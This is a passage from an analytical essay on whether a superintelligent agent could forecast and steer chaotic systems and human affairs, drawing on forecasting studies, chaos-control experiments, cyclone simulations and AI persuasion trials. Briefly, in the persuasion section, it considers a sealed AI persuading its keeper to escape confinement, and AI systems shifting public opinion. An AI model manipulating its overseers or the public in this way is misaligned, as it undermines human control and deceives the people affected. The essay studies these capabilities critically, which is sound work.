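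People who live under a dictatorship have good reason to hide how close they are to joining a protest. In 1991 the economist Timur Kuran used this concealment to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everybody, including many who took part.

This ignorance comes from lack of access, unlike quantum uncertainty, so an agent that could read everyone's messages would have far less of it. Software can already gather scattered facts that someone has written down. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that the AI forecasting company Preseen's system answered one question by reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and another by monitoring Vatican newsletters. The article's author works with Preseen. But a person may not know whether he would join a protest until he is standing in the square, and then his earlier messages can't contain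 that decision.

People also respond to forecasts. AI Impacts describes financial markets as "anti-inductive" because when somebody discovers a pattern in prices, people trade on it until it disappears. A forecaster who keeps the pattern secret can profit for a while, but their own trades move the price.

### Six years in the life of a child

These reasons to expect limits don't show how well people actually forecast. Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) describe the largest test on individual lives, the Fragile Families Challenge, in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*.

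The organisers used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around the year 2000. Researchers had interviewed the families at the child's birth and at ages one, three, five and nine, and had recorded 12,942 variables on 4,242 families. They had also collected data at age fifteen but had not yet released them. The organisers chose six outcomes from the age-fifteen data, including the child's school grades, the household's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. They gave 160 research teams the outcomes for half the families and asked them to predict the rest.

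Each team's score measured how much its predictions reduced the squared error compared with guessing the average for everyone. A perfect forecast would score 1, and guessing the average would score 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Many teams used elaborate machine learning, but the best entries were only slightly better than a simple regression on four variables chosen by a sociologist. The teams' predictions were also much closer to one another than to what happened to the children.

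Six years is short compared with the plans people attribute to a superintelligence. But the teams had to forecast what would happen to individual families from old questionnaires, with no information from after the child turned nine. A social worker who visited every month would know far more. A government that wanted to reduce evictions would care about the total across thousands of families, which is easier to forecast than who will be evicted.

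### World politics, five to twenty-five years ahead

In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), specialists forecast political and economic events one to five years ahead. They struggled to do better than well-informed people from other fields, and often failed to beat a simple extrapolation of past frequencies. Their accuracy fell as they forecast further ahead, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the kind of event. The main study contained no data on forecasts beyond five years, so Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, reject the view, often drawn from the study, that such forecasts are futile.

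Tetlock had, however, also asked a few longer-range questions. In 1988 and 1997 he asked forecasters how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last outcomes became known in 2022. He and his colleagues chose these subjects to give forecasters "a sporting chance". It would be hopeless to predict who will be president in 25 years, and too easy to predict that Iceland will not build a nuclear bomb. Borders and nuclear arsenals change slowly, and the researchers kept only subjects on which between 5 and 25 per cent of cases changed over 25 years.

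Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on borders. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators on the study, calls it surprising that experts could still distinguish countries that acquired nuclear weapons from those that did not as far as 25 years ahead. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on subjects where expertise had not helped even at short range. These results fit an earlier argument by Tetlock and two co-authors. The political scientist Robert Jervis had stressed how often actions in world politics have indirect and unintended effects. According to the newsletter Predictions, they replied that such effects leave "pockets of predictability".

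This study can establish little more than a narrow area where specialists forecast better. Tetlock and colleagues list small samples, crude measures of expertise, a flawed probability scale and forecasters who had little time to think. The result also depends on how one stretch of history turned out. The specialists' advantage grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a nuclear bomb before 2022, but vanished when they supposed that a nuclear war had occurred.

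Long forecasts also demand some arithmetic that people find difficult. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1 per cent a year and the years are independent, then the chance of at least one within a century is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

If an event has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, a forecaster who adds up the yearly chances over a century gets 100 per cent, and one who averages them gets 1 per cent. Such mistakes make long forecasts worse even when the forecaster understands the world well, and a machine could easily avoid them.

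### Economic forecasts over half a century

Economic records go back far enough to test longer forecasts on many series at once. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024) used 136 annual series, most of them running from the 1870s to 2020. The series covered ten quantities, including GDP growth per person, inflation and interest rates, in up to 18 countries. Starting with the first 48 years of each series, they used six simple statistical models to produce ranges for the average over the next 10, 25 or 50 years. Each range was meant to contain the true average 68 per cent of the time. They then moved the starting point forward one year at a time, repeating the test until the data ran out.

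A model that passes this test is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often things happen. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about that day's weather. A useful forecast must also be sharp, which means narrow when the forecast is a range.

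Lunsford and West therefore also used an error score that adds the width of the range to a penalty of 6.25 times the distance by which the truth fell outside it. The table gives median results for two of their models. One assumes that a series tends to return to its long-run average, which suits quantities like GDP growth. The other assumes that a series wanders without any such tendency, which suits quantities like interest rates. The last two columns compare each model with a simple one that forecasts the historical average and treats every year as independent.

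| Series and model | Years averaged | Ranges containing the truth (target 68%) | Width relative to plain model | Error score relative to plain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth-like, returns to average | 10 | 70% | 1.4 | 0.99 |
| | 25 | 66% | 1.5 | 0.99 |
| | 50 | 54% | 1.6 | 1.01 |
| Interest-like, wanders | 10 | 70% | 2.9 | 0.52 |
| | 25 | 72% | 6.5 | 0.83 |
| | 50 | 78% | 12.3 | 0.91 |

Lunsford and West judge these models reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years, but find none that is at 50 years. The 78 per cent in the bottom row is a median. The figure was below 44 per cent for a quarter of the samples, so the median's closeness to the target does not show good calibration.

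For the growth-like series, the better calibrated model scored about the same as the plain one even over ten years, so by the standard of the prediction horizon, its forecasts had no extra skill left within a decade. It was still well calibrated at 25 years because its ranges were wide enough to reflect the uncertainty. The wandering model did have skill with interest rates at ten years, where it roughly halved the error score. Over 50 years, its advantage shrank to 9 per cent and its ranges were twelve times as wide as the plain model's.

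An earlier version of the work, summarised in the US National Bureau of Economic Research's *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, projects long-term interest rates of 1 per cent, with a range from −1.7 to 3.7 per cent. A finance minister can use this range to judge how much risk to prepare for, but not to tell whether borrowing will be cheap.

The failure at 50 years is weaker evidence of a limit than it might appear, because each series has room for only two 50-year forecasts that don't overlap, and the first, from 1919 to 1968, includes the Depression and the Second World War in every country. The forecasts are of the average over the whole period, so the success at 25 years doesn't mean that anyone could forecast the interest rate in the twenty-fifth year.

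### AI forecasters and the best humans

General-purpose AI systems have recently become good at forecasting. The usual human benchmark is "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench continually compares the two on questions about published statistics, such as share prices, and on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

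The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas teams that discuss and revise their forecasts do better. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute itself concedes that its human baseline is growing less reliable.

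Good Judgment also suspects that the systems copy the market. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. In the forum post *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August. Among those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 had done worse than the price they were given, and none had clearly beaten it once he allowed for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median was among those that failed to beat it. Parity on market questions near the top of the table may therefore mean mainly that people and machines both stay close to the same price.

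The forecasting platform Metaculus compares bots with new human forecasts. In early 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of leading bots by an average of 1.25 points per question on 99 questions, a margin small enough to be luck. Professionals had won by an average of 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the 2026 comparison, nine of the ten professionals still individually outscored every bot.

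On 5 September 2026, an AI won one of Metaculus's seasonal cups for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth, and that the winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours on the winning system. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in the summer of 2025, one of Metaculus's own simpler bots came 37th among the 51 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. The cup is open to anyone, so its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best.

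All these tests have short lead times. The cup's forecasts extend about four months ahead, and the 99 questions resolved between January and May. A system can join ForecastBench's main table 50 days after submitting forecasts, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far are skewed towards the shortest lead times.

Success at forecasting months ahead is poor evidence of skill at forecasting decades ahead, which requires a different kind of knowledge. Metaculus instructs its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo, since the world usually changes slowly. Suppose a trade agreement has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing in any month. Someone who bets that it will survive for four months will be right 92 per cent of the time, but over twenty years the same bet will be right less than 1 per cent of the time. A useful forecast over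 that period would have to include what replaces the agreement.

AI systems will also answer long-range questions. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked one system whether Americans' rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040, and five minutes later it gave him a 7 per cent probability. Its reasoning was sensible, but nobody can score the forecast until 2040. A forecaster at the British startup Mantic told the Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge in forecasts spanning years, although AI forecasters have not existed long enough for a rigorous test.

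Planning also needs conditional forecasts, which state what would happen if the agent did one thing or another. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary forecasting questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind superforecasters.

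### Is the limit in the world or in the forecaster?

When a forecast of human affairs fails, the fault may lie in the method, in the data or in the world itself. The squared error splits neatly into these parts. Let Y be the outcome and f the forecast. Let D be the data the forecaster has, and let S be the fullest knowledge of the present that physics permits anyone to have. Then the average squared error is

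E[Var(Y | S)] + E[Var(E[Y | S] | D)] + E[(E[Y | D] − f)²].

Here E means an average, Var means a variance, or spread, and the bar means "given". The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even with the best possible measurements and unlimited computing power. The middle term comes from measurable facts that the forecaster lacks, and the last from poor use of the data the forecaster has. A superintelligence could eliminate nearly all of the last term and, with enough sensors, part of the middle one. It could reduce the first only by acting on the world.

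A limit lies with the forecasters if others can do better. In 2015 the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably at 300 days as ordinary forecasters could at 60. Both groups were forecasting the same world, so its unpredictability did not explain the ordinary forecasters' limit at 60 days. The specialists' success with nuclear proliferation is evidence of the same kind. But even if everyone does badly, someone else might do well, because all the forecasters may lack the same facts.

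In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams given the same data predicted life outcomes with much the same modest accuracy, so better methods probably have little left to extract from data of that kind and quantity. The results don't show whether the remaining error came from missing facts or real unpredictability. To investigate this, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families at length for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They concluded that a good deal of the error came from things the surveys had not measured or could not have, including events after the last interview. A better survey might have recorded some of these, but a survey taken when the children were nine could not have recorded what happened to them at twelve.

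Lunsford and West's models are further from the limit of what can be foreseen, since each used only the past values of a single series. Their results show how far ahead such models can predict, but hardly anything about how far a forecaster who also knows about demography, technology and politics could. The near-tie between AI systems and superforecasters could mean that both are approaching the limit of what anyone can know four months ahead, or only that both read the same news.

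Measuring the first term directly would require rerunning history from the same starting point. Selz and Craig could do that with a simulated atmosphere, and researchers have done something similar with people on a small scale. In 2006 Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts invited 14,341 people to a website where they could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some visitors could not see other people's choices. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight "worlds", each of which began with no downloads and showed its visitors how often others in the same world had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere in the rankings. One song that ranked 26th among listeners who chose independently came first in one world and 40th in another.

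This limits how accurately anyone who knows only the songs and the public's general taste can forecast, however clever they are. An agent that knew each visitor personally might still have foreseen some of the differences between the eight worlds, because they contained different people. Computer games can be repeated exactly. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, in which a researcher can reload a saved position, change one thing and observe the whole spread of outcomes. No one knows how closely a game's spread of outcomes resembles that of real politics.

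Astral Codex Ten suggests removing all knowledge of recent events from an AI and asking it to forecast them, which would give results at once instead of after decades. If the AI forecast the last thirty years well, that would show that people had been missing something knowable. If it forecast them badly, the cause could be too little surviving data, a weak model or a future that was still open.

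## Can an agent control what it cannot predict?

Limits on forecasting restrict a superintelligence only if its plans need long forecasts. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees all winter without forecasting the weather, because it measures the temperature and turns on the heating whenever the room gets too cold. Critics of the limiting argument think an agent could steer many chaotic systems in much the same way.

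### The dispute over pinball

Gwern Branwen, an essayist and LessWrong reader, called Heninger's inference a non sequitur. He argues that the conclusion about skill doesn't really depend on the calculation, because Heninger could have drawn the same conclusion if the calculation had given 120 or 1,200 bounces instead of twelve.

Gwern's main evidence is how experts play pinball, which Heninger's own page describes. They catch the ball on a flipper, one of the small bats at the bottom of the table, and hold it there. Then they aim for a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to the flippers. Each catch removes the error that has built up since the last shot, so they only have to predict the few moments until the next catch. According to Gwern, professionals can play for days without losing a ball, and they stop mainly because they are tired.

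Heninger draws the opposite lesson from the same facts. In his idealised game, the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the three disks, but no launch can be precise enough to do this for more than about twelve bounces. In his view, experts who keep the ball away from the chaotic parts of the table are conceding that they cannot control it there. He adds in a footnote that this makes the game rather boring, and that some tables release extra balls once a player has used a ramp a few times. He guesses that the designers do this to bring the chaos back.

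The two men are mostly talking about different targets. No player can produce a particular sequence of twenty bounces among the disks with flippers alone, but an expert can reach a high score repeatedly. Gwern imagines an agent with two choices, one leading to total chaos and the other to the largest possible reward. The agent should always take the reward, and it never has to learn anything about the chaos. That is correct but assumes that a safe choice exists, and there may not be one for a player with three balls in motion at once or a general whose enemy is trying to create confusion.

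Expert pinball players perform consistently well, although they could not predict where the ball would go if it got in among the disks. Heninger therefore goes too far when he writes that someone who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy for performing consistently well.

A player who can correct the ball's course after the launch can achieve even the long run of bounces. Suppose a camera locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre after each bounce, and an electromagnet under the table then corrects its course. With Heninger's dimensions, the remaining error grows to roughly half a millimetre by the next disk, where the magnet corrects it again. The ball can keep bouncing as long as the power stays on. A superintelligence acting in the world has to obey only the laws of physics, so it could use this kind of control even though Heninger could fairly object that the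 game is no longer pinball. Gwern lists many other ways to cheat, such as opening the back of the machine and changing the score.

### Speed, knowledge and strength

Gwern also makes a more general claim, that speed of control, quality of prediction and strength of intervention can substitute for one another. The horizon formula makes this precise. Suppose an agent knows the state of a system to within an error δ, errors grow at the rate λ, and the agent makes a correction every τ units of time. By the time of the next correction the error has grown to about δ × e^(λτ). If the largest correction the agent can make is U, it keeps control only while

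δ × e^(λτ) ≤ U, or equivalently τ ≤ (1/λ) ln(U/δ).

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the prediction horizon again, with U in place of the largest tolerable error. So the agent's forecasts only have to be accurate enough until the next correction, however long it wants to stay in control. If errors double every day and the agent can correct errors up to eight times as large as its measurement error, it has to act at least once every three days. An agent that acts more often can manage with worse measurements or weaker corrections.

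A robot hand built at the University of Tokyo is an extreme case of using speed instead of prediction. It wins every game of rock-paper-scissors against people without modeling what they are thinking. A high-speed camera detects which shape the human hand is starting to form, and the robot forms the winning shape within milliseconds. Gwern cites this robot and the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped fusion reactor. Fast, fairly simple controllers keep adjusting the magnets around the reactor's turbulent hot gas, which would otherwise escape almost at once.

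One of Gwern's arguments is weaker. He says that chaotic systems must be very insensitive most of the time because they are so sensitive at the points where they cross from one pattern of motion to another, so an agent can concentrate on avoiding the crossings. This is true of some systems, but not all. On Heninger's table, every bounce multiplies the error at least fivefold, so the agent has to keep making corrections.

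### A saying attributed to von Neumann

Gwern appeals to the mathematician John von Neumann, who led the project that produced the first successful computer weather forecasts. People often credit von Neumann with the words "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* traces them to *Infinite in All Directions*, a book in which the physicist Freeman Dyson recalls a talk von Neumann gave at Princeton around 1950. Dyson was paraphrasing von Neumann almost forty years later, so the quotation is poor evidence of what von Neumann said but reasonable evidence of what he hoped. Von Neumann himself discussed deliberate climate control in a 1955 essay for the magazine *Fortune*.

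The hope rests on the idea that if small disturbances have large effects on the weather, a small push in the right place should too. Dyson argued that von Neumann was mistaken, because a small push to a chaotic system just produces a different chaotic motion. This is a good objection to a single push. But two years after Dyson's book appeared in 1988, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke at the University of Maryland published a method that uses a long series of pushes.

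### Holding a chaotic system on a regular path

A chaotic system typically has infinitely many regular orbits, but they are unstable, so the system never stays on any of them for long. It does pass close to each one sooner or later, and the method of Ott, Grebogi and Yorke uses these near passes.

1. Choose an unstable orbit that would serve the agent's purpose. Find out from observation how fast the system moves away from it, and how the system responds to a small change in some adjustable setting.
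2. Do nothing until the system happens to come close to the chosen orbit.
3. Change the setting by the small amount that will put the system back on the orbit at the next step.
4. Measure the system again, work out the next small change, and continue in this way.

The logistic map is a standard example. It is a rule for getting from one value of x to the next:

x → r x(1 − x).

We can think of x as the size of an insect population, as a fraction of some maximum, and of r as a growth rate that the agent can adjust slightly. With r = 3.9, the population varies chaotically between roughly 0.10 and 0.98. But a population of exactly 1 − 1/r, or about 0.7436, would stay the same for ever.

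If the population differs from 0.7436 by a small amount d, then one step later it differs by about −1.9d, so the deviation changes sign and nearly doubles. Raising r by a small amount Δr for that step adds about 0.19Δr to the result. The next deviation is therefore about

−1.9d + 0.19Δr,

which is zero when Δr is ten times d.

Suppose the population reaches 0.7476, which is 0.004 too high. If the agent does nothing, the next value is 0.7359, and the deviation grows to about 0.008. If the agent instead raises r by 0.04, to 3.94, for that one step, the next value is 0.7435, and the deviation is only about 0.0001. The next correction to r is only about 0.001, in the other direction. An agent that can change r by no more than 0.04 has to wait until the population comes within 0.004 of the target. This window covers less than a hundredth of the population's range, so the wait is typically about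 a hundred steps.

Now suppose every measurement of the population is wrong by up to 0.001. A forecast that starts from such a measurement is worthless after about a dozen steps. But the controlled population stays within about 0.002 of its target indefinitely, because each correction removes the effect of the previous measurement's error, leaving only the effect of the latest one. The agent can therefore predict the population a million steps ahead, which it couldn't do without intervening.

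With small changes to r, however, the agent can hold the population only on orbits that the system already has. To keep it at 0.6, the agent would have to make a much larger change, lowering r to 2.5. Deviations from 0.6 would then halve at every step instead of growing, so the agent would no longer have to observe the population.

The method also works outside mathematics. In 1990 the physicist William Ditto and colleagues used it on a metal ribbon that was buckling chaotically in a changing magnetic field, and made the ribbon move regularly by adjusting the field very slightly. Two years later Alan Garfinkel and colleagues used a related technique on pieces of rabbit heart that a drug had made beat irregularly. They timed small electrical pulses according to the most recent beats, and the tissue began to beat in a repeating pattern.

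Random disturbances from outside make control harder, because a large one can knock the system out of the window where small corrections are enough. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) shows that an agent with a modest aim can sometimes keep control with corrections smaller than the disturbances. The method is to find a "safe set" of states, from which a limited correction can always return the system to the set, whatever the disturbance. In one test, the aim was only to keep the Lorenz system, a highly simplified model of a fluid heated from below, from falling into an unwanted pattern of motion. With disturbances of up to 0.080 per step, corrections of up to 0.055 were enough.

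### Controlling the weather in a computer

Meteorologists also used the Lorenz system when they first studied control with realistically limited knowledge. A graph of the system's motion looks like a butterfly. The state circles one wing for a while and then switches unpredictably to the other. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz’s butterfly attractor*, tried to keep the state on one wing. They ran the equations to represent nature and gave a separate control program only noisy measurements of the result.

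The program received new measurements every eight time steps, or about nine times per loop of the wing. It combined them with its earlier forecasts into three slightly different estimates of the current state, and ran each forward for about four loops. If any forecast switched wings, the program pushed nature slightly at each of the next seven steps. It calculated the direction of the push by comparing a forecast that switched with one that did not, and pushes in random directions were ineffective.

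Each run lasted 8,000 steps, about 107 loops, and counted as a success only if the state never left its wing. A forecast from measurements this accurate would be useless after roughly five loops, according to the horizon formula. The table shows how many of 40 runs succeeded at each push size, using forecasts four loops ahead.

| Size of each push | Successes out of 40, measuring all three variables | Successes out of 40, measuring one variable (x) |
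|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 39 | 40 |
| 0.05 | 39 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 33 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 29 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 36 |

The program could control nature with pushes of 0.05, which is about a sixth of its typical error about where the state is and less than a tenth of the distance the state moves by itself in one step. Many of these pushes failed to prevent the switch they were meant to prevent, but Miyoshi and Sun found that the pushes' accumulated effect was essential to success. Larger pushes worked less well. A push of 0.5 moves the state about as far as it moves by itself in one step, and pushes of that size did harm when the program made them in response to false alarms.

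More surprisingly, the program did better when it measured only one variable, even though its estimates of the state were almost three times less accurate. This was probably because its three estimates were further apart, so at least one was more likely to indicate a coming switch.

The program still had to predict, but forecasts of only a few loops were enough to keep control for more than a hundred. Control nearly always failed when forecasts were shorter than two and a half loops, because a switch takes about 2.3 loops to develop and a program that cannot predict it acts too late.

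Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) later tried the same approach on a larger model, with many variables arranged in a ring like points around a circle of latitude. In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, they used small pushes to avoid extreme values, even though they observed the model only partially and imperfectly. *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method* (2024) adds a political constraint to a similar experiment by assuming that society would permit intervention only when most of the forecasts show an extreme event within about a day. In *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025), small pushes kept a simple model of atmospheric eddies below a threshold that it would otherwise exceed about a tenth of the time. This worked in all four seasons, and the model continued to oscillate naturally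 below the threshold.

An agent can also aim to preserve a system's long-run pattern without controlling its details. *Dynamics tuning with reservoir computer control* (2026) describes a controller based on a reservoir computer, a type of neural network that takes little computation to train. The researchers changed the strength of the forcing that drives a ring of eight variables, a change that would normally shrink or enlarge the region in which the system moves. The controller kept the system close to its original region. The equivalent for weather would be holding the climate steady after the conditions that determine it had changed.

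All these are toy models. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) reports what was, to the researchers' knowledge, the first published test of this kind of control in a realistic simulation of the atmosphere. A control program removed water vapour from the lowest layer of air around an idealised tropical cyclone once an hour for three days. The program had no access to the true state of the simulated storm. Each hour it ran 100 one-hour forecasts and calculated which small changes would best raise the pressure at the storm's centre, since a higher central pressure means a weaker storm.

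The program weakened the storm with five of six settings, failing only with the one that required it to concentrate its interventions most narrowly. Removing moisture was most useful about 250 kilometres from the centre, around the ring of thunderclouds that surrounds the eye. The area affected at any one time could be smaller than 1,000 square kilometres, whereas an earlier study had concluded that cooling the ocean surface would require treating about 100,000. Sawada and colleagues do not claim that real cyclones are controllable. They tried each setting on one simulated storm and did not estimate a success rate. The program's forecasts also came from the same model that generated the storm, so it was never tested with a faulty theory of the weather.

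They also describe a dilemma for any controller of a chaotic system. Sensitivity to small changes lets the controller steer the system with little effort, but it also limits how far ahead the controller can forecast, and it needs those forecasts to choose its changes well. Many earlier simulations of weather control avoided this dilemma by giving the controller exact knowledge of what the weather would do without intervention, further ahead than anyone could really predict. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) confirms the sensitivity, at least in models. Small changes to the starting conditions, made in a particular pattern, strongly altered five-day forecasts of cyclones' tracks in both an AI weather model and a physical one. The right pattern varied considerably between storms, so an agent would have to work it out for each one.

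Attempts to weaken real storms have been much less encouraging. In Project Stormfury, which ran from 1962 to 1981, American aircraft dropped silver iodide into hurricanes, but the researchers never established a reliable effect. Unseeded hurricanes went through changes similar to those seen after seeding.

In 2022 the Japanese government began a research programme that aims to control typhoons and torrential rain by 2050. Its published results so far are simulations. In one, reported by Japan's Cabinet Office, spreading three tonnes of dry ice over a square 24 kilometres wide reduced the heaviest rainfall by more than 10 per cent. In another, from the funding agency JST (2026), an intervention reduced a region's total rainfall by 4 per cent. These reductions might prevent some floods, but they are far from full control of the weather.

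### A spacecraft on an unstable orbit

Engineers have had more success in space. For years, NASA used very little fuel to steer a spacecraft through a system of three bodies moving under one another's gravity, which was Amodei's example of a chaotic system.

The spacecraft ISEE-3 left Earth in 1978 to orbit a point about 1.5 million kilometres towards the Sun, where the combined gravity of the Sun and the Earth lets a spacecraft keep pace with the Earth. Orbits around this point are unstable. A deviation doubles roughly every 16 days, so an uncorrected spacecraft would drift away within a year. Engineers tracked ISEE-3 from the ground and kept it in orbit there for more than three years by firing its thrusters briefly every few months. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke later described this kind of control in general terms.

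In 1982 NASA decided to use the ISEE-3 spacecraft's remaining fuel to send it to a comet. Its engines were far too weak to take it there directly, so engineers sent it on a series of long loops near the Earth and past the Moon five times. A small change of course before each pass made a large difference to the path afterwards. The last pass, about 120 kilometres above the lunar surface, sent the spacecraft towards the comet Giacobini–Zinner, and in September 1985 it became the first to fly through a comet's tail. Troy Shinbrot and colleagues cited the flight in a 1993 review of chaos control as an example of how sensitivity to small changes can help an agent with little power.

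Space is unusually favourable for this kind of steering. Almost nothing disturbs a spacecraft, astronomers know the positions of the Moon and planets very accurately, and NASA's plans don't affect the Moon's path.

### Shifting opinions without forecasting anyone

People do react to plans, and nobody has equations for them, but an agent may still be able to steer them if it cares only about averages. The largest direct comparison of AI and expert human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, 6,923 people held almost 19,000 text conversations with AI systems or with human persuaders, who included champion debaters and professional fundraisers. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14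 minutes.

The AI systems moved the average rating about 13 points further towards the proposal than a chat about an unrelated subject did. Elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them, moved it by 8 points. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

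The AI systems did this without a psychological profile of each person. The researchers gave them all the same general strategy of supplying information, and the advantage over humans held in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined. Other research is divided on whether tailoring messages to the individual helps. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one earlier study that found messages fitted to a person's psychological profile significantly more persuasive, and another that found only small effects from personalisation.

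The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from speed. They wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. This is consistent with Gwern's view that speed can make up for a lack of insight. But the AI systems also read and answered each reply, so the experiments don't show how much of their advantage came from feedback.

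An average can be predictable even when individuals are not. Suppose, for illustration, that people's ratings change by an average of 13 points in the intended direction, with a standard deviation of 25. About three people in ten will not move in that direction, and nobody can predict which ones. Yet the average change among a thousand people will almost always lie between 11 and 15 points. This calculation assumes that people respond independently. When they influence one another, as listeners did in the song-download experiment, the average can become unpredictable as well.

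The results are much weaker evidence of lasting control. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, between 5 and 10 months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, people were asked to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI had raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers, but when the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was still detectable. To keep opinions from shifting back, an agent would probably have to keep talking to people, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations preserve or increase the effect.

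The experiments also don't show precise control. Moving an average by 13 points might win a close referendum if the change lasted until the vote, but it wouldn't ensure that a particular minister signed a particular order. The sealed AI in the story about the nanofactories had one keeper to persuade, so an effect on the average would have been little help to it. It would have needed several attempts, or an outcome that many people could bring about.

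### What control requires

An agent cannot steer a system that it cannot reach. A persuasive argument, for example, has no effect on someone who never reads it. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part in long conversations, and they point out that outside an experiment, people can ignore a message and platforms can require users to prove who they are. Greater intelligence may help an agent get past these barriers.

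The agent also needs observations that arrive in time. In the logistic map, if the agent learns about a deviation of 0.004 one step late, the deviation has grown to nearly 0.008, and correcting it takes a change in r of nearly 0.08 instead of 0.04. Each further step of delay almost doubles the necessary change. Sawada and colleagues gave their control program hourly measurements of wind, temperature and humidity about every ten kilometres throughout the storm, with temperatures accurate to about a tenth of a degree. No existing network observes a cyclone over the open ocean in that much detail. In human affairs, some of the most useful observations arrive very late. A government that changes how schools teach reading may wait ten years to see the effect on employment.

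The agent must also be able to act strongly enough and in the right place. The interventions in the simulated cyclone were small compared with the whole storm, but they would require cutting evaporation from the sea surface by a quarter to a half. A thin chemical film on the water can reduce evaporation by up to half in ideal conditions, but nobody knows whether it would work on a real ocean under a cyclone. Ships or aircraft would also have to move the treated patch from hour to hour.

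Finally, the available actions must be able to bring the system to the target. Small changes in r cannot hold the insect population at 0.6, however fast and accurate the agent is. Other agents can also put a target out of reach. Each conversation in the persuasion experiments had only one persuader, but in an election, the other side would have AI systems too. If two people want different room temperatures, and one controls a heater and the other an air conditioner, the result depends mainly on which machine is more powerful, and a better thermometer would not help either of them much.

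## How much must an agent observe in order to steer?

The magnet under the pinball table would be useless without its camera. The American mathematician Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948 to study communication lines, and engineers can use it to calculate how much an agent must observe to steer.

### Uncertainty in bits

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain the state of a system is. If a ball is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes, its position has an entropy of three bits, because it takes three yes-or-no questions to find it. The general formula, which also covers states that are not equally likely, is

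H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

X is the state, p(x) is the probability that X has the value x, and Σ means adding up over all values. If the ball is in the first box half the time, and otherwise equally likely to be in any of the other seven, the entropy falls to about 2.4 bits.

Mutual information is the average amount by which an observation reduces this uncertainty. If C is what the controller observes, and H(X|C) is the entropy that remains on average afterwards, then

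I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C).

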